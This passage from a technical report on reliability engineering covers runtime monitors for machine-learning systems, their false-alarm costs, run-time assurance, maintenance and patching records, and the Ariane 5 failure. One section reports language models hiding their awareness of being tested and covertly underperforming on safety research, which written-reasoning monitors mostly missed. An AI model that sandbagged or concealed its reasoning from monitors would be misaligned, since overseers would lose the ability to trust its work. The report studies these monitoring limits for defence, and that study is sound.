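### What a monitor can check

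| What the monitor checks | Example | Must someone describe the failure in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Flag an image darker than almost all the training images | No, but the monitor needs a sample of normal inputs |
| The model's uncertainty | Flag an answer to which the model gives a low probability | No |
| Internal activity | Flag a pattern unlike those that accompany correct answers | No, unless the monitor looks for one particular pattern |
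| Outputs | Block a refund larger than the fare | Usually |
| Limits of safe action | Brake before a robot reaches a wall | Yes, but not what causes it |

To set a safety limit on a system's actions, designers only need to describe the harm to prevent. A rule that stops a robot before it hits a wall works the same way whether a software fault, a strange shadow or a bad command sent the robot towards it.

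Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that such rules work well when engineers can measure the system's state and write down the hazards. This is difficult for a neural network that finds runways in photographs. No simple program could check the network by doing the same job, and a rule about the values of individual neurons would mean nothing to a safety engineer. Developers therefore turn to monitors that learn from data what normal operation looks like.

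Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs can catch failures that nobody had listed in advance. But unfamiliar inputs only tend to accompany failure, so these monitors can raise an alarm when the model is right and miss its errors on familiar inputs.

Output monitors for agents have to check more than the final reply. Naveed and colleagues point out that a correct answer can hide an unsafe action the agent took along the way. For example, a booking agent might give a customer the right refund after opening another customer's file.

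### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 uses, and its monitor catches 90% of the failures but raises a false alarm on 1% of correct uses. In a million uses, the monitor catches nine of the ten failures and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

In general, if the failure rate is *p*, the coverage *c* and the false-alarm rate *a*, the share of alarms that are real is

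*cp* ÷ [*cp* + *a*(1 − *p*)].

Raising the coverage to 100% would barely help, since only one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make one alarm in 112 real.

Whether the monitor is worth having depends on what each alarm costs to handle. If that cost is *k* and each caught failure saves *h*, the monitor pays for itself, leaving aside its running costs, when

*cph* > *k* × [*cp* + *a*(1 − *p*)].

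The table shows what the company pays per failure caught at 90% coverage, assuming a clerk checks each alarm at a cost of $2.

| Failure rate | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $24 | $4 | $2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2,200 | $220 | $24 |
| 1 in 10 million | $222,000 | $22,000 | $2,200 |

In the earlier comparison of safeguards, an uncaught failure of the booking agent cost $1,000. At one failure per 100,000 uses and $2 per alarm, a monitor with 1% false alarms would cost more than it saved, while one with 0.1% would be well worth using. The monitor's budget in that comparison was $40,000 for a million uses. That would pay for at most 20,000 alarms, so the false-alarm rate would have to stay below 2% even if the monitor itself were free.

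The response to an alarm matters as much as the monitor. Asking a customer to confirm a cancellation takes almost no effort, so a company can tolerate many needless requests. Abandoning a landing is expensive and carries risks of its own. Clerks may also become careless when 1,100 alarms arrive for each real failure. If they wrongly dismiss a third of the real ones, they catch six failures instead of nine at the same cost.

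A second check on the flagged uses can reduce the load. If it keeps 90% of the real failures and 1% of the false alarms, about eight real failures and 100 false alarms remain. This assumes that the second check works equally well on the cases the first one got wrong, which is optimistic if both rely on similar signals.

The 90% coverage is also hard to establish. If a company reviewed a million uses and found ten failures, nine of which the monitor had caught, the 95% confidence interval for coverage would run from about 55% to 99.7%. Planting known failures gives a larger sample, but only of kinds somebody has already thought of.

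### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

Many researchers who develop monitors for neural networks test them on out-of-distribution detection, the task of distinguishing inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked whether a monitor that does this well also catches the network's errors.

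The researchers paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained new kinds of objects, some contained ordinary images with blur or altered brightness, and some came from adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected all of those and accepted everything else.

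Even this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios with new kinds of objects, its most favourable case, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse with altered images and attacks. It also rejected many correct answers. For example, moderate brightening reduced one network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected every brightened image would have rejected a correct answer four times out of five.

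The result would look much worse in ordinary use, where unfamiliar inputs are less common. Let *u* be the share of inputs that show new kinds of object, on which the network is always wrong, and let *e* be its error rate on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches

*u* ÷ [*u* + (1 − *u*)*e*]

of all the errors. With an error rate of 6.3% on familiar images, that is 94% if half of the inputs are of new kinds, but only 14% if 1% are.

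Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, which flags internal activity outside the range recorded in training, caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such advantage when the researchers scored the same monitors on unfamiliar inputs. A company that relied on the usual rankings could therefore choose the wrong monitor.

Later experiments have mostly supported this distinction. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) covered 56 models and 21 detectors, and found that the detectors could distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model had misclassified. The detectors therefore do more than pick out inputs that are hard for the model. This helps in detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a detector that separates unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones well will tend to miss the model's errors on familiar images.

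Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same network in two ways on photographs of 100 kinds of object. One method, which pastes pieces of training images into each other, made the network better at flagging handwritten digits as unfamiliar but worse at flagging its own mistakes on photographs. They propose scoring each input for both familiarity and confidence, and accepting the network's answer only if both scores are high enough.

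Using two scores helped when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training images, but the familiarity score added little when they were similar. This is a serious limitation, because a fire detector is more likely to receive images of steam, which looks like smoke, than images as different as handwritten digits. One of the measures also uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images, including the unfamiliar ones. An operator has to set the thresholds before the unfamiliar inputs arrive, and will probably get somewhat worse results.

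The scoring can even count a correct rejection as a mistake. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a separate image model, SAM3, to check an object detector. When the detector reports a bottle, the monitor uses SAM3 to search the image for bottles and rejects the report if SAM3 finds none in that place. On one test, the benchmark counted 5.00% of familiar objects as wrongly rejected. But 4.73 of those 5 percentage points were detector errors, such as naming the wrong object or reporting one where there was nothing. The other 0.27 points were real objects that SAM3 had failed to confirm.

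Faulty test sets can distort the results further. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. The usual score is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.326 on the faulty benchmark and 0.911 after a correction to the protocol.

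### Monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a task closer to a real safety application. A small neural network had to locate the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The network was wrong on about 20% of the test images, partly because an answer counted as correct only if the box it drew around the runway closely matched the true position.

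One monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach. Another rejected images whose brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges was extreme. A third checked the network's internal activity against the range recorded for correct detections. The table shows their results, converted to the share of errors caught and the share of correct images rejected.

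| Monitor | All images rejected | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image appearance | 19.1% | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal activity | 10.6% | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would catch 41% of the errors. The error rate fell from 20.2% to 17.7% on the images that were kept. Internal activity was the best single signal, achieving most of that reduction with about a quarter of the rejections. The position and appearance monitors did hardly better than chance.

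Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined catch was close to the sum of their separate catches. This is weak evidence, since monitors that rejected images at random would show nearly the same pattern. They acknowledge that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. However, they deliberately chose a simple appearance monitor, and the position monitor is also meant to keep the network from running in conditions it was not built for.

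They then added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images, testing five kinds of damage at three strengths each, for 15 conditions in total. In six conditions the appearance monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting at least 99.8% of the images. Under the weakest noise, the network was still right on 68% of the images that the monitor rejected. Such a monitor is useful for detecting a damaged camera, but it cannot pick out the images on which the network fails. Under a medium frosted-glass blur, which nearly doubled the network's error rate to 39%, the monitor caught only about 16% of the errors.

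### Blind spots that a monitor shares with its model

The internal-activity monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, did badly on damaged ones. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The monitor caught fewer than 6% of these errors and rejected 46% of the correct images, so when it raised an alarm, the network was probably right. This is likely because the monitor examines the activity behind each runway the network reports, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway completely and the network reports nothing.

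Training data can produce a similar weakness. Guérin and colleagues explain that developers usually fit a monitor to the same data as the model, to capture what normal inputs look like. Suppose the people who labelled the images marked every snow-covered stop sign as "no sign". The model learns to ignore these signs, and the monitor learns to treat the model's activity on them as normal. When a car meets one, the model will miss the sign and the monitor will not flag the error.

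Guérin and colleagues found a partial remedy in fitting the monitor without the training images that the model misclassifies. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. With such images left out, Outside-the-Box caught an average of 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no increase in false alarms. This would not help with the snow-covered signs, because the model's answers match the wrong labels and so count as correct.

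In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that monitors relying on a classifier's own features or uncertainty have a built-in problem. A network trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that separate cats from dogs. If a fox has the same values on those features as a typical dog, the network will be confident and its activity will look normal. The features may not contain the information a monitor would need to identify the fox. A monitor that relies on uncertainty can also flag a familiar input, such as a blurred picture of a cat. Li, Lu and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not solve the problem.

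A shared blind spot matters more as the model improves. Suppose 95% of a model's failures are ordinary ones, of which the monitor catches 95%, and the other 5% come from a blind spot, of which it catches none. The monitor then catches about 90% of all failures. If engineers repair nine-tenths of the ordinary failures, its coverage falls to 62%, even though the monitor has not changed. A coverage figure measured on one model therefore may not hold for its successor.

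A monitor trained differently from the main model, such as the SAM3 check on the object detector, should share fewer of its blind spots. It takes more compute, because a second large model has to process each image. Since separately made models also fail on some of the same inputs, a company needs to measure how many of the main model's actual errors the monitor catches.

### A simple controller that takes over

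Run-time assurance avoids some of these problems by not trying to judge whether the learned system is right. A learned controller steers the vehicle while a monitor repeatedly calculates whether a simpler backup controller, verified by conventional methods, could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over now. If waiting any longer would make that impossible, the backup takes control.

The switch has to happen some distance before the danger itself. A vehicle moving at speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and maximum braking *b*, needs a distance of

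*vt* + *v*² ÷ (2*b*)

to stop. The taxiing aircraft in Pai's example needed about 66 metres, with a pilot who took three seconds to react. An automatic brake that reacted in half a second would need about 27 metres, so it could leave the learned controller in charge for longer. If the engineers assumed dry tarmac and the surface is icy, both figures are too short.

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, though it monitors a human pilot rather than a learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point from which it could recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The system waits until the last moment because pilots who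 fly low on purpose would not tolerate frequent false alarms.

The system did not need to detect that the pilot had passed out. Run-time assurance, like limits on an agent's powers, works without a list of failures or an estimate of their frequency. The chance of an accident then depends mainly on the sensors, the monitor and the backup, which engineers know how to analyse. A tower missing from the terrain map would still be a hazard.

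Switching to a backup works only if there is a known safe state and a reliable way to reach it from wherever the switch happens. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a manoeuvre such as a climb, and enough height and speed to complete it. The monitor also has to measure how close the danger is without relying on the learned system. It cannot do this for a runway detector if the camera is the only source of that information.

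The same idea can work for some actions that language models take. If an agent is about to delete a database or pay out a large refund, stopping and calling a person is usually safe. When the model gives advice, there is often no such safe fallback. A refusal may harm someone who needs urgent medical information, and no simple program can calculate how close a paragraph is to being dangerously wrong.

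### Reading a language model's internal activity

For open-ended work, developers mostly monitor what a language model writes, including the reasoning it writes before answering. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that researchers at Anthropic expect this to become less effective because their Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the company's monitors mostly missed Astra's covert underperformance on safety research.

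One alternative is to translate the model's internal activity into words. At each point in a text, this activity is a long list of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model together. One turns the numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The closer the recovered numbers are to the originals, the higher the reward, so a description that leaves out important information scores badly.

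This method doesn't require anyone to specify a failure in advance, but someone still has to decide which descriptions are worrying. Anthropic used the descriptions to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for interpreting test results because a model may behave differently when it is not being tested. In another experiment, AI agents were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had access to the descriptions.

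Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so a description can read well and help to recover the numbers but still be wrong about what the model is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 by other means. Such checks are practical for an investigator with a few suspicious cases, but too slow for a monitor that must block an action before it happens.

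Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved their interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, towards practical uses such as monitoring. Google DeepMind's team described this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), after years of more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

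Monitors would probably need a very low false-alarm rate to be practical at large scale. A monitor that read a billion conversations a day and raised a false alarm on one in 1,000 would produce a million false alarms daily. Checking them at $2 each would cost about $730 million a year. A company could afford to check a small sample by hand and leave the rest to a cheaper automatic check, but it would then need to know how many real failures the automatic check missed.

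## Service records: what maintenance and updates do to failure rates

After a monitor catches a failure, engineers still have to repair the fault, replace the part or install a new version. Records from years of ordinary use show how much this maintenance helps. Airlines found that replacing most parts at a fixed age achieved little. IBM's records showed that most software faults were too rare for a typical customer to gain from fixing them in advance. The failure rates of learned systems can rise with age because the world around them changes, even though the systems do not wear out like tires.

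### When replacement by age helps

Replacing a working part prevents failures only if a new part is less likely to fail than the old one. Engineers often describe this with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a part survives to age *t* is

exp(−(*t*/*L*)^*k*),

and the failure rate at that age is

(*k*/*L*) × (*t*/*L*)^(*k* − 1).

*L* sets the timescale and *k* sets the shape. The failure rate falls with age if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The table uses an *L* of 1,000 hours and assumed costs of $100 for a planned replacement and $1,000 for a failure.

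| Failure rate | Chance that a new part fails within 100 hours | Same chance for a part 1,000 hours old | Cost per 1,000 hours, replacing only after failure | Cost per 1,000 hours, also replacing at age 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (*k* = 0.5) | 27% | 5% | $500 | $2,280 |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 10% | 10% | $1,000 | $1,290 |
| Rising (*k* = 2) | 1% | 19% | $1,130 | $610 |

If a part's failure rate is constant, an old part is as good as a new one, so planned replacement only adds expense. If the rate is falling, planned replacement swaps a part that has worked so far for one that may have a manufacturing defect. Planned replacement is worthwhile only if the rate is rising and a failure costs enough more than a planned replacement. ReliaWiki's *Preventive Maintenance* warns that planned maintenance can look too expensive if a company forgets to count the production it loses in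 a breakdown.

Falling failure rates are common in computing. Los Alamos National Laboratory recorded about 23,000 failures over nine years on more than 20 systems, mostly large clusters. The times between failures fit a Weibull distribution with a falling failure rate, so a system became less likely to fail in the next hour the longer it had run since its last failure.

### What airlines learned from their records

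Airlines once assumed that all equipment wore out, so they overhauled it at fixed ages. In 1974 the US Department of Defense commissioned United Airlines to report on how the industry planned its maintenance, as AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47* recounts. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap published the report in 1978. Much of their evidence came from a period when United was rapidly lengthening the time between overhauls. To check whether this made parts less reliable, the airline plotted each part's chance of failure against the time since its installation, overhaul or repair.

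The failure-rate curves took six shapes. Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns* notes that only 4% of the items followed the bathtub curve, which many engineers had assumed was typical, and that 89% had no wear-out zone.

| How the chance of failure changed with age | Share of items | Could an age limit help? |
|---|---|---|
| High at first, then steady or slowly rising, then a distinct wear-out period | 4% | Possibly |
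| Steady or slowly rising, then a distinct wear-out period | 2% | Possibly |
| Slowly rising, with no distinct wear-out age | 5% | Usually not |
| No wear-out zone (three shapes combined) | 89% | No |

The parts that wore out were mostly simple, such as tires and brake pads. A jet engine can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so engine failures are spread over a wide range of ages. Of 50 newly installed engines, 21 failed within 2,000 hours. Their average age at failure was 861 hours, but the failures did not cluster around that average.

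According to three months of records for an engine type used on the Boeing 737, an engine with no age limit would run for an average of 1,811 hours before failing, a rate of 0.55 failures per 1,000 hours. Removing every engine that reached 1,000 hours would cut the rate to 0.37, but the workshop would handle more than twice as many engines. Avoiding each failure would take about 4.5 planned removals, so the limit would save money only if a failure cost more than about 4.5 times as much as a planned removal.

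WBDG, a US guide to building design, quotes Nowlan and Heap's conclusion that an age limit alone would have "little or no effect on the failure rate". This fits the 89% of items without a wear-out zone, but it is too strong for the 737 engine, whose failure rate would fall by a third. Overhaul increased failures in some complex items, because they failed most often just after the work.

Airlines therefore moved towards condition checks, in which mechanics inspect a part regularly and replace it only if they find signs of trouble. One engine had 24 bolts holding an air seal in place, and losing the seal would cause major damage. Mechanics turned the fan slowly and listened for broken bolts rattling inside. The engine could stay in service with up to three broken bolts, but if there were more, mechanics had to inspect it with an internal camera within 75 hours. Such checks work only if the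 part gives a detectable warning, mechanics know when to act on it, and the time between the warning and the failure is reasonably consistent.

The percentages count kinds of items and don't measure how much harm their failures do. Age limits remained important for some critical parts subject to metal fatigue. The curves also cannot show what happens beyond the age at which the airline removed every unit. Still, Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* found a similar result in a different fleet, with no relationship between overhaul time and reliability in most cases. Another Reliabilityweb article describes a possible flaw in such data. If crews replace worn parts without recording it, an item that does wear out seems to stay reliable as it gets older.

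### IBM's rarest faults

The IBM data that Littlewood reproduces, which include faults that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years, come from a 1984 study by E. N. Adams. The rates varied widely, according to *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987). In IBM's stable released products, the most troublesome faults each caused a failure about every 18 months, while more than half of the faults each caused one less than once in 1,500 years. Removing over 60% of the faults could reduce a product's failure rate by less than 3%.

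For example, 60 faults that each cause a failure once every 1,500 years would together cause one failure in 25 years, while two faults that each cause a failure every 18 months would cause about 33.

The number of faults engineers have removed is therefore a poor guide to reliability. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in use. One explanation is that these modules were tested most thoroughly, but there was no record of the testing effort to confirm it.

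Adams asked whether customers should install fixes before a fault had caused them any trouble. Most of the benefit of doing so came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which users found early. Adams concluded that, for most faults found after the software had hundreds of months of use, a typical customer should install the fix only after the fault caused a problem.

The reason is that a fix can introduce new faults. Suppose a fault causes λ failures a year, the customer will use the software for *T* years, and the fix itself causes an average of *b* failures. If all the failures are equally bad, installing the fix helps only when

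λ*T* > *b*.

A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years has a λ*T* of 0.002 over ten years, so a fix is worth installing only if it causes fewer than one failure per 500 installations. If the fault causes a failure every 18 months, λ*T* is 6.7, and even a rather unreliable fix is an improvement. The same reasoning suggests that maintenance becomes less useful as a product matures. If 60 fixes together remove 3% of the failures, a single bad fix that adds 3% cancels nearly all their benefit.

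This argument works when a failure is a nuisance, but it works badly when one failure could kill someone, because waiting for the first problem means accepting a death. It also depends on people encountering faults by accident. An attacker searches for an input that causes a failure, so a security fault that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years can cause harm within days.

### Patching under pressure

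By November 2026, AI tools had made security faults much easier to find. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly release addressed 1,235 security faults, compared with 63 a year earlier. Suppose a company installed every fix and one in 1,000 caused an outage. The company would then average more than one outage a month, up from about one every 16 months.

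Between November 12 and 17, a series of outages hit large American organisations. The table lists their effects and stated causes, mostly from an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

| Organisation | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and other workplace services failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix begun over the summer, combined with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
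| Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stopped nationwide for over four hours | A newly installed router flooded the network |
| United Airlines | About 150 delayed flights | A system outage, without details |
| JPMorgan Chase | Delayed transactions | A software bug |
| Apple | App Store and other services disrupted | An internal update |
| Marriott | Trouble signing in | An unspecified technical issue |
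| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network went offline | Scheduled maintenance |

Four of the seven explanations involve a change to a system. Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reports that the NSA's statement mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, was more specific and attributed the agency's outage to security patching. The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) reports that Clayton told Congress these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

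Some outside experts were less sure. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the head of a technology company calls pure coincidence statistically improbable and suspects a shared vendor, update or other dependency. But outages with separate immediate causes can still become more frequent for a shared reason, such as hurried patching. Suppose outages this visible normally happen once a week on average. The chance of six or more in a week would be about one in 1,700. If hurried patching tripled the rate everywhere, the chance would rise to about 8%, without any common vendor or attacker. This shows only that hurried patching could produce such a cluster. Nobody can calculate how unlikely the week was without a reliable figure for the normal rate.

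Companies are also under pressure to patch quickly because delay gives attackers more time, but a quick fix may break the system. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) reports that of about 100,000 software vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, 1,363 were known to have been exploited. A company could install fixes for those first and test the other fixes more carefully. But the list of exploited vulnerabilities is always out of date, and attackers now use AI to work backwards from a patch to the vulnerability it repairs.

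An update can also disable every copy of a system at once. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Richardson, in *Key learnings from the days the digital world stood still*, notes that recovery required restarting machines in safe mode with administrator privileges, which was slow for companies with computers in many places. A spare computer with the same automatic updates would probably have failed too, so a backup protects against bad updates only if it receives updates later.

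### Faults that a restart clears

Some software becomes less reliable the longer it runs, because errors build up in its working state even though the program stays the same. This is called software ageing. For example, a program with a memory leak fails to release memory it no longer needs. If it has a gigabyte to spare and loses two megabytes an hour, it will run out after about 500 hours, or three weeks. Small numerical errors can accumulate in the same way. A clock that ticks ten times a second and loses a ten-millionth of a second at each tick will be 0.36 seconds slow after 100 hours.

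A planned restart lowers the failure rate by returning the program to a clean state. AT&T has used this approach, called software rejuvenation, in its billing applications. The fault remains in the code and errors build up again, but the program never runs long enough for them to cause a failure.

Restarts cause downtime too. Suppose a crash causes an hour of downtime and a planned restart causes two minutes. Over three weeks, the leaking program would be down for an hour if left to crash, six minutes with weekly restarts, 42 minutes with daily restarts and almost 17 hours with hourly restarts. Restarts also don't prevent failures that depend only on the input.

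### Learned systems after deployment

A trained model's parameters stay the same until someone changes them, so replacing an old copy with an identical new one achieves nothing. The model's failure rate can still rise because its surroundings change. Naveed and colleagues describe several causes, including changes in the incoming data, failures in the systems that supply it, and changes in the relationships the model learned.

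The formula for the probability of failure per use, *p* = Σ π(*x*) *f*(*x*), helps to distinguish input drift from changes in the world. Input drift changes π(*x*), the frequency of each request. If an airline opens a new route and customers start asking its agent about unfamiliar visa rules, requests that the agent handles badly become more common. A change in the world can alter *f*(*x*), the probability of failure on each request. If the airline shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an agent that still applies the old rule starts giving wrong answers to the same questions. Retraining may help in both cases. But if a data feed has started sending prices in the wrong currency, engineers need to repair the feed, and retraining on its data could teach the model the mistake.

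Performance can also decline where engineers are not measuring it. Naveed and colleagues give the example of a recommendation model whose accuracy on stored test data stays stable while its users become less satisfied.

Retraining on a schedule resembles replacing a part at a fixed age, so it makes sense only if the failure rate rises with time since training. Suppose drift adds *g* to the failure rate every day, the system handles *u* uses a day, each failure does harm *h*, and each retraining costs *c*. If the company retrains every *T* days, the average daily cost of drift and retraining is

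*c*/*T* + *uhgT*/2.

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* ÷ (*uhg*)).

The booking agent handles 10,000 requests a day, and each failure costs $1,000. If drift raises its failure rate by one per million requests each day and retraining costs $20,000 including tests, the best interval between retrainings is about 63 days. If each new version also causes an average of $60,000 in damage through new faults, the full cost is $80,000 and the best interval doubles to about 126 days. If there is no drift, the company should not retrain on a schedule.

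Estimating *g* is difficult. In this example, drift would cause only about 20 extra failures over the 63 days, and staff might not notice them all. Evidence from other companies is little help, because most of what Naveed and colleagues found on generative AI was non-academic material, including vendors' claims.

A company could instead retrain a model when a check shows it is necessary, as airlines do with engine maintenance. Nowlan and Heap's conditions for such a check are harder to satisfy for a model. A change in the mix of requests is easy to measure, but it may do no harm. A fall in accuracy matters more, but measuring it requires the correct answers, which may arrive weeks later or never. A policy change can also make the model wrong at once, without the gradual warning that a growing crack gives. For changes the company makes itself, such as a new refund rule, the decision to change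 the rule is the better trigger for retraining.

### Updates that repair some cases and break others

An update can lower a model's average error rate and still cause failures on requests that the previous version handled correctly. If an update cuts the error rate from 5% to 4%, it may have introduced no new errors. At the other extreme, it may have fixed every old error and introduced new ones on 4% of requests. Over a million requests, that would be 50,000 fixes and 40,000 new failures. The new failures may also do more harm, because staff have learned to work around the old ones and may have tuned a monitor to catch them.

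Testers need to compare the two versions request by request to find such cases. For ordinary software too, Mills and colleagues treat every corrected version as a new product, which may be worse than the last and gets only limited testing before another replaces it. They model the average time to failure after *c* changes as

*M* × *R*^*c*,

where *M* is the initial average and *R* is the typical effect of a change. If *R* is 1.1, ten changes make the average time to failure 2.6 times as long. If *R* is 0.95, ten changes shorten it by 40%. A single *R* is convenient, but Adams's data suggest that the benefit of a fix shrinks once engineers have removed the frequent faults. A trend from early repairs may therefore make later updates look more useful than they are.

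Some evidence from before an update can still apply afterward. Suppose reviewers found no failures in three million uses of the old version, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at one failure per million uses. The company replays those requests through the new version, which takes a different action on 0.5% of them. If future requests are similar, the old evidence still covers the other 99.5%. But without a review, every changed action could be wrong, so the bound rises to about 5,001 failures per million uses.

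Reviewers could then check 3,000 of the 15,000 changed actions, chosen at random. If they found no failures, the upper bound for changed actions would be one in 1,000. The bound for all uses would be

1 in a million + 0.005 × 0.001 = 6 in a million,

with at least 90% confidence that both parts of the calculation hold. This takes far less work than reviewing another three million uses.

Replay is easiest when each request stands alone. In a conversation, the customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply, so a recorded conversation may stop making sense once the new version answers differently. Language models also vary their wording from run to run, so testers should compare actions, such as the amount of a refund, rather than exact text. If the mix of requests has changed since the recording, replay cannot show how the new version handles requests missing from the recording.

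### What the records leave out

A service record contains only the failures that someone noticed. Even in aviation, a backup part can fail without the crew knowing, so engineers record its age at discovery rather than at failure. A learned system's errors can also go unnoticed. The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to complain. If customers report one failure in 20 and a new feedback button raises this to one in 10, reports will double even though the model fails no more often.

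A service record that combines several software versions, as Waymo's mileage does, can hide a decline in reliability. Suppose an old version failed ten times in ten million uses and its replacement has failed ten times in one million. The combined rate is about 1.8 failures per million uses, but the version now in service fails at more than five times that rate.

Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of use as well as a count of failures. Schroeder and Gibson had both for about 100,000 computer disks. The manufacturers' figures implied that at most 0.88% would fail each year, but annual replacement rates of 2–4% were common and some reached 13%. A similar comparison for the outages of November 2026 would require the number of updates organisations installed that week, including those that caused no trouble. The disk records count replacements rather than failures, and a technician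 may replace a disk that still works.

Failures may fall after an update for reasons unrelated to it. Companies often release updates after a bad month, when a return to normal would lower the failure rate anyway. A company can get better evidence by keeping a randomly chosen tenth of its users on the old version for a few weeks, so that both versions face the same conditions. It should not do this if the old version has a dangerous fault, and a few weeks may be too short to show a difference in rare failures.

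## Incident reports: failures that no one had listed

Incident reports can often explain how a failure got past a system's safeguards, because investigators start from one failure and work back through the tests, monitors and backups that should have prevented it. A service record may show only that the system failed. The four cases here are the loss of a rocket in 1996 and three sets of language-model failures from 2026.

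### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight and broke up 39 seconds after the start of its ignition sequence. It carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software. One supplied the flight data while the other ran alongside, ready to take over. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the findings of the independent inquiry board.

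Each unit converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, in which the largest value is 32,767. On this flight the number was too large, which caused an error, and the specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The backup shut down first and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

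The backup and the shutdown rule made sense as protection against broken hardware, because a broken unit should stop and let a healthy one take over. Here both units were healthy. Engineers had also looked for this type of software error and identified seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they reasoned that those three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

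That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, which used practically the same software. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Ariane 4 flights never produced the input that triggered the fault, so no number of successful launches could have revealed it.

Ariane 5 did not need the calculation that failed. The calculation aligned the guidance unit before lift-off and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, a feature designed to let earlier Ariane rockets restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Those rockets had used the feature once, in 1989, and the developers kept it on Ariane 5 so that the software would stay the same.

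A ground test with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the problem. Nobody ran one, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. The simulations of complete flights used software models instead of the real units, partly for technical reasons and partly because the engineers assumed the units had already passed their own tests.

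The failure was obvious at once, and the board explained it within 45 days. Investigators recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch site, read their memories, and reproduced the shutdown in a simulation.

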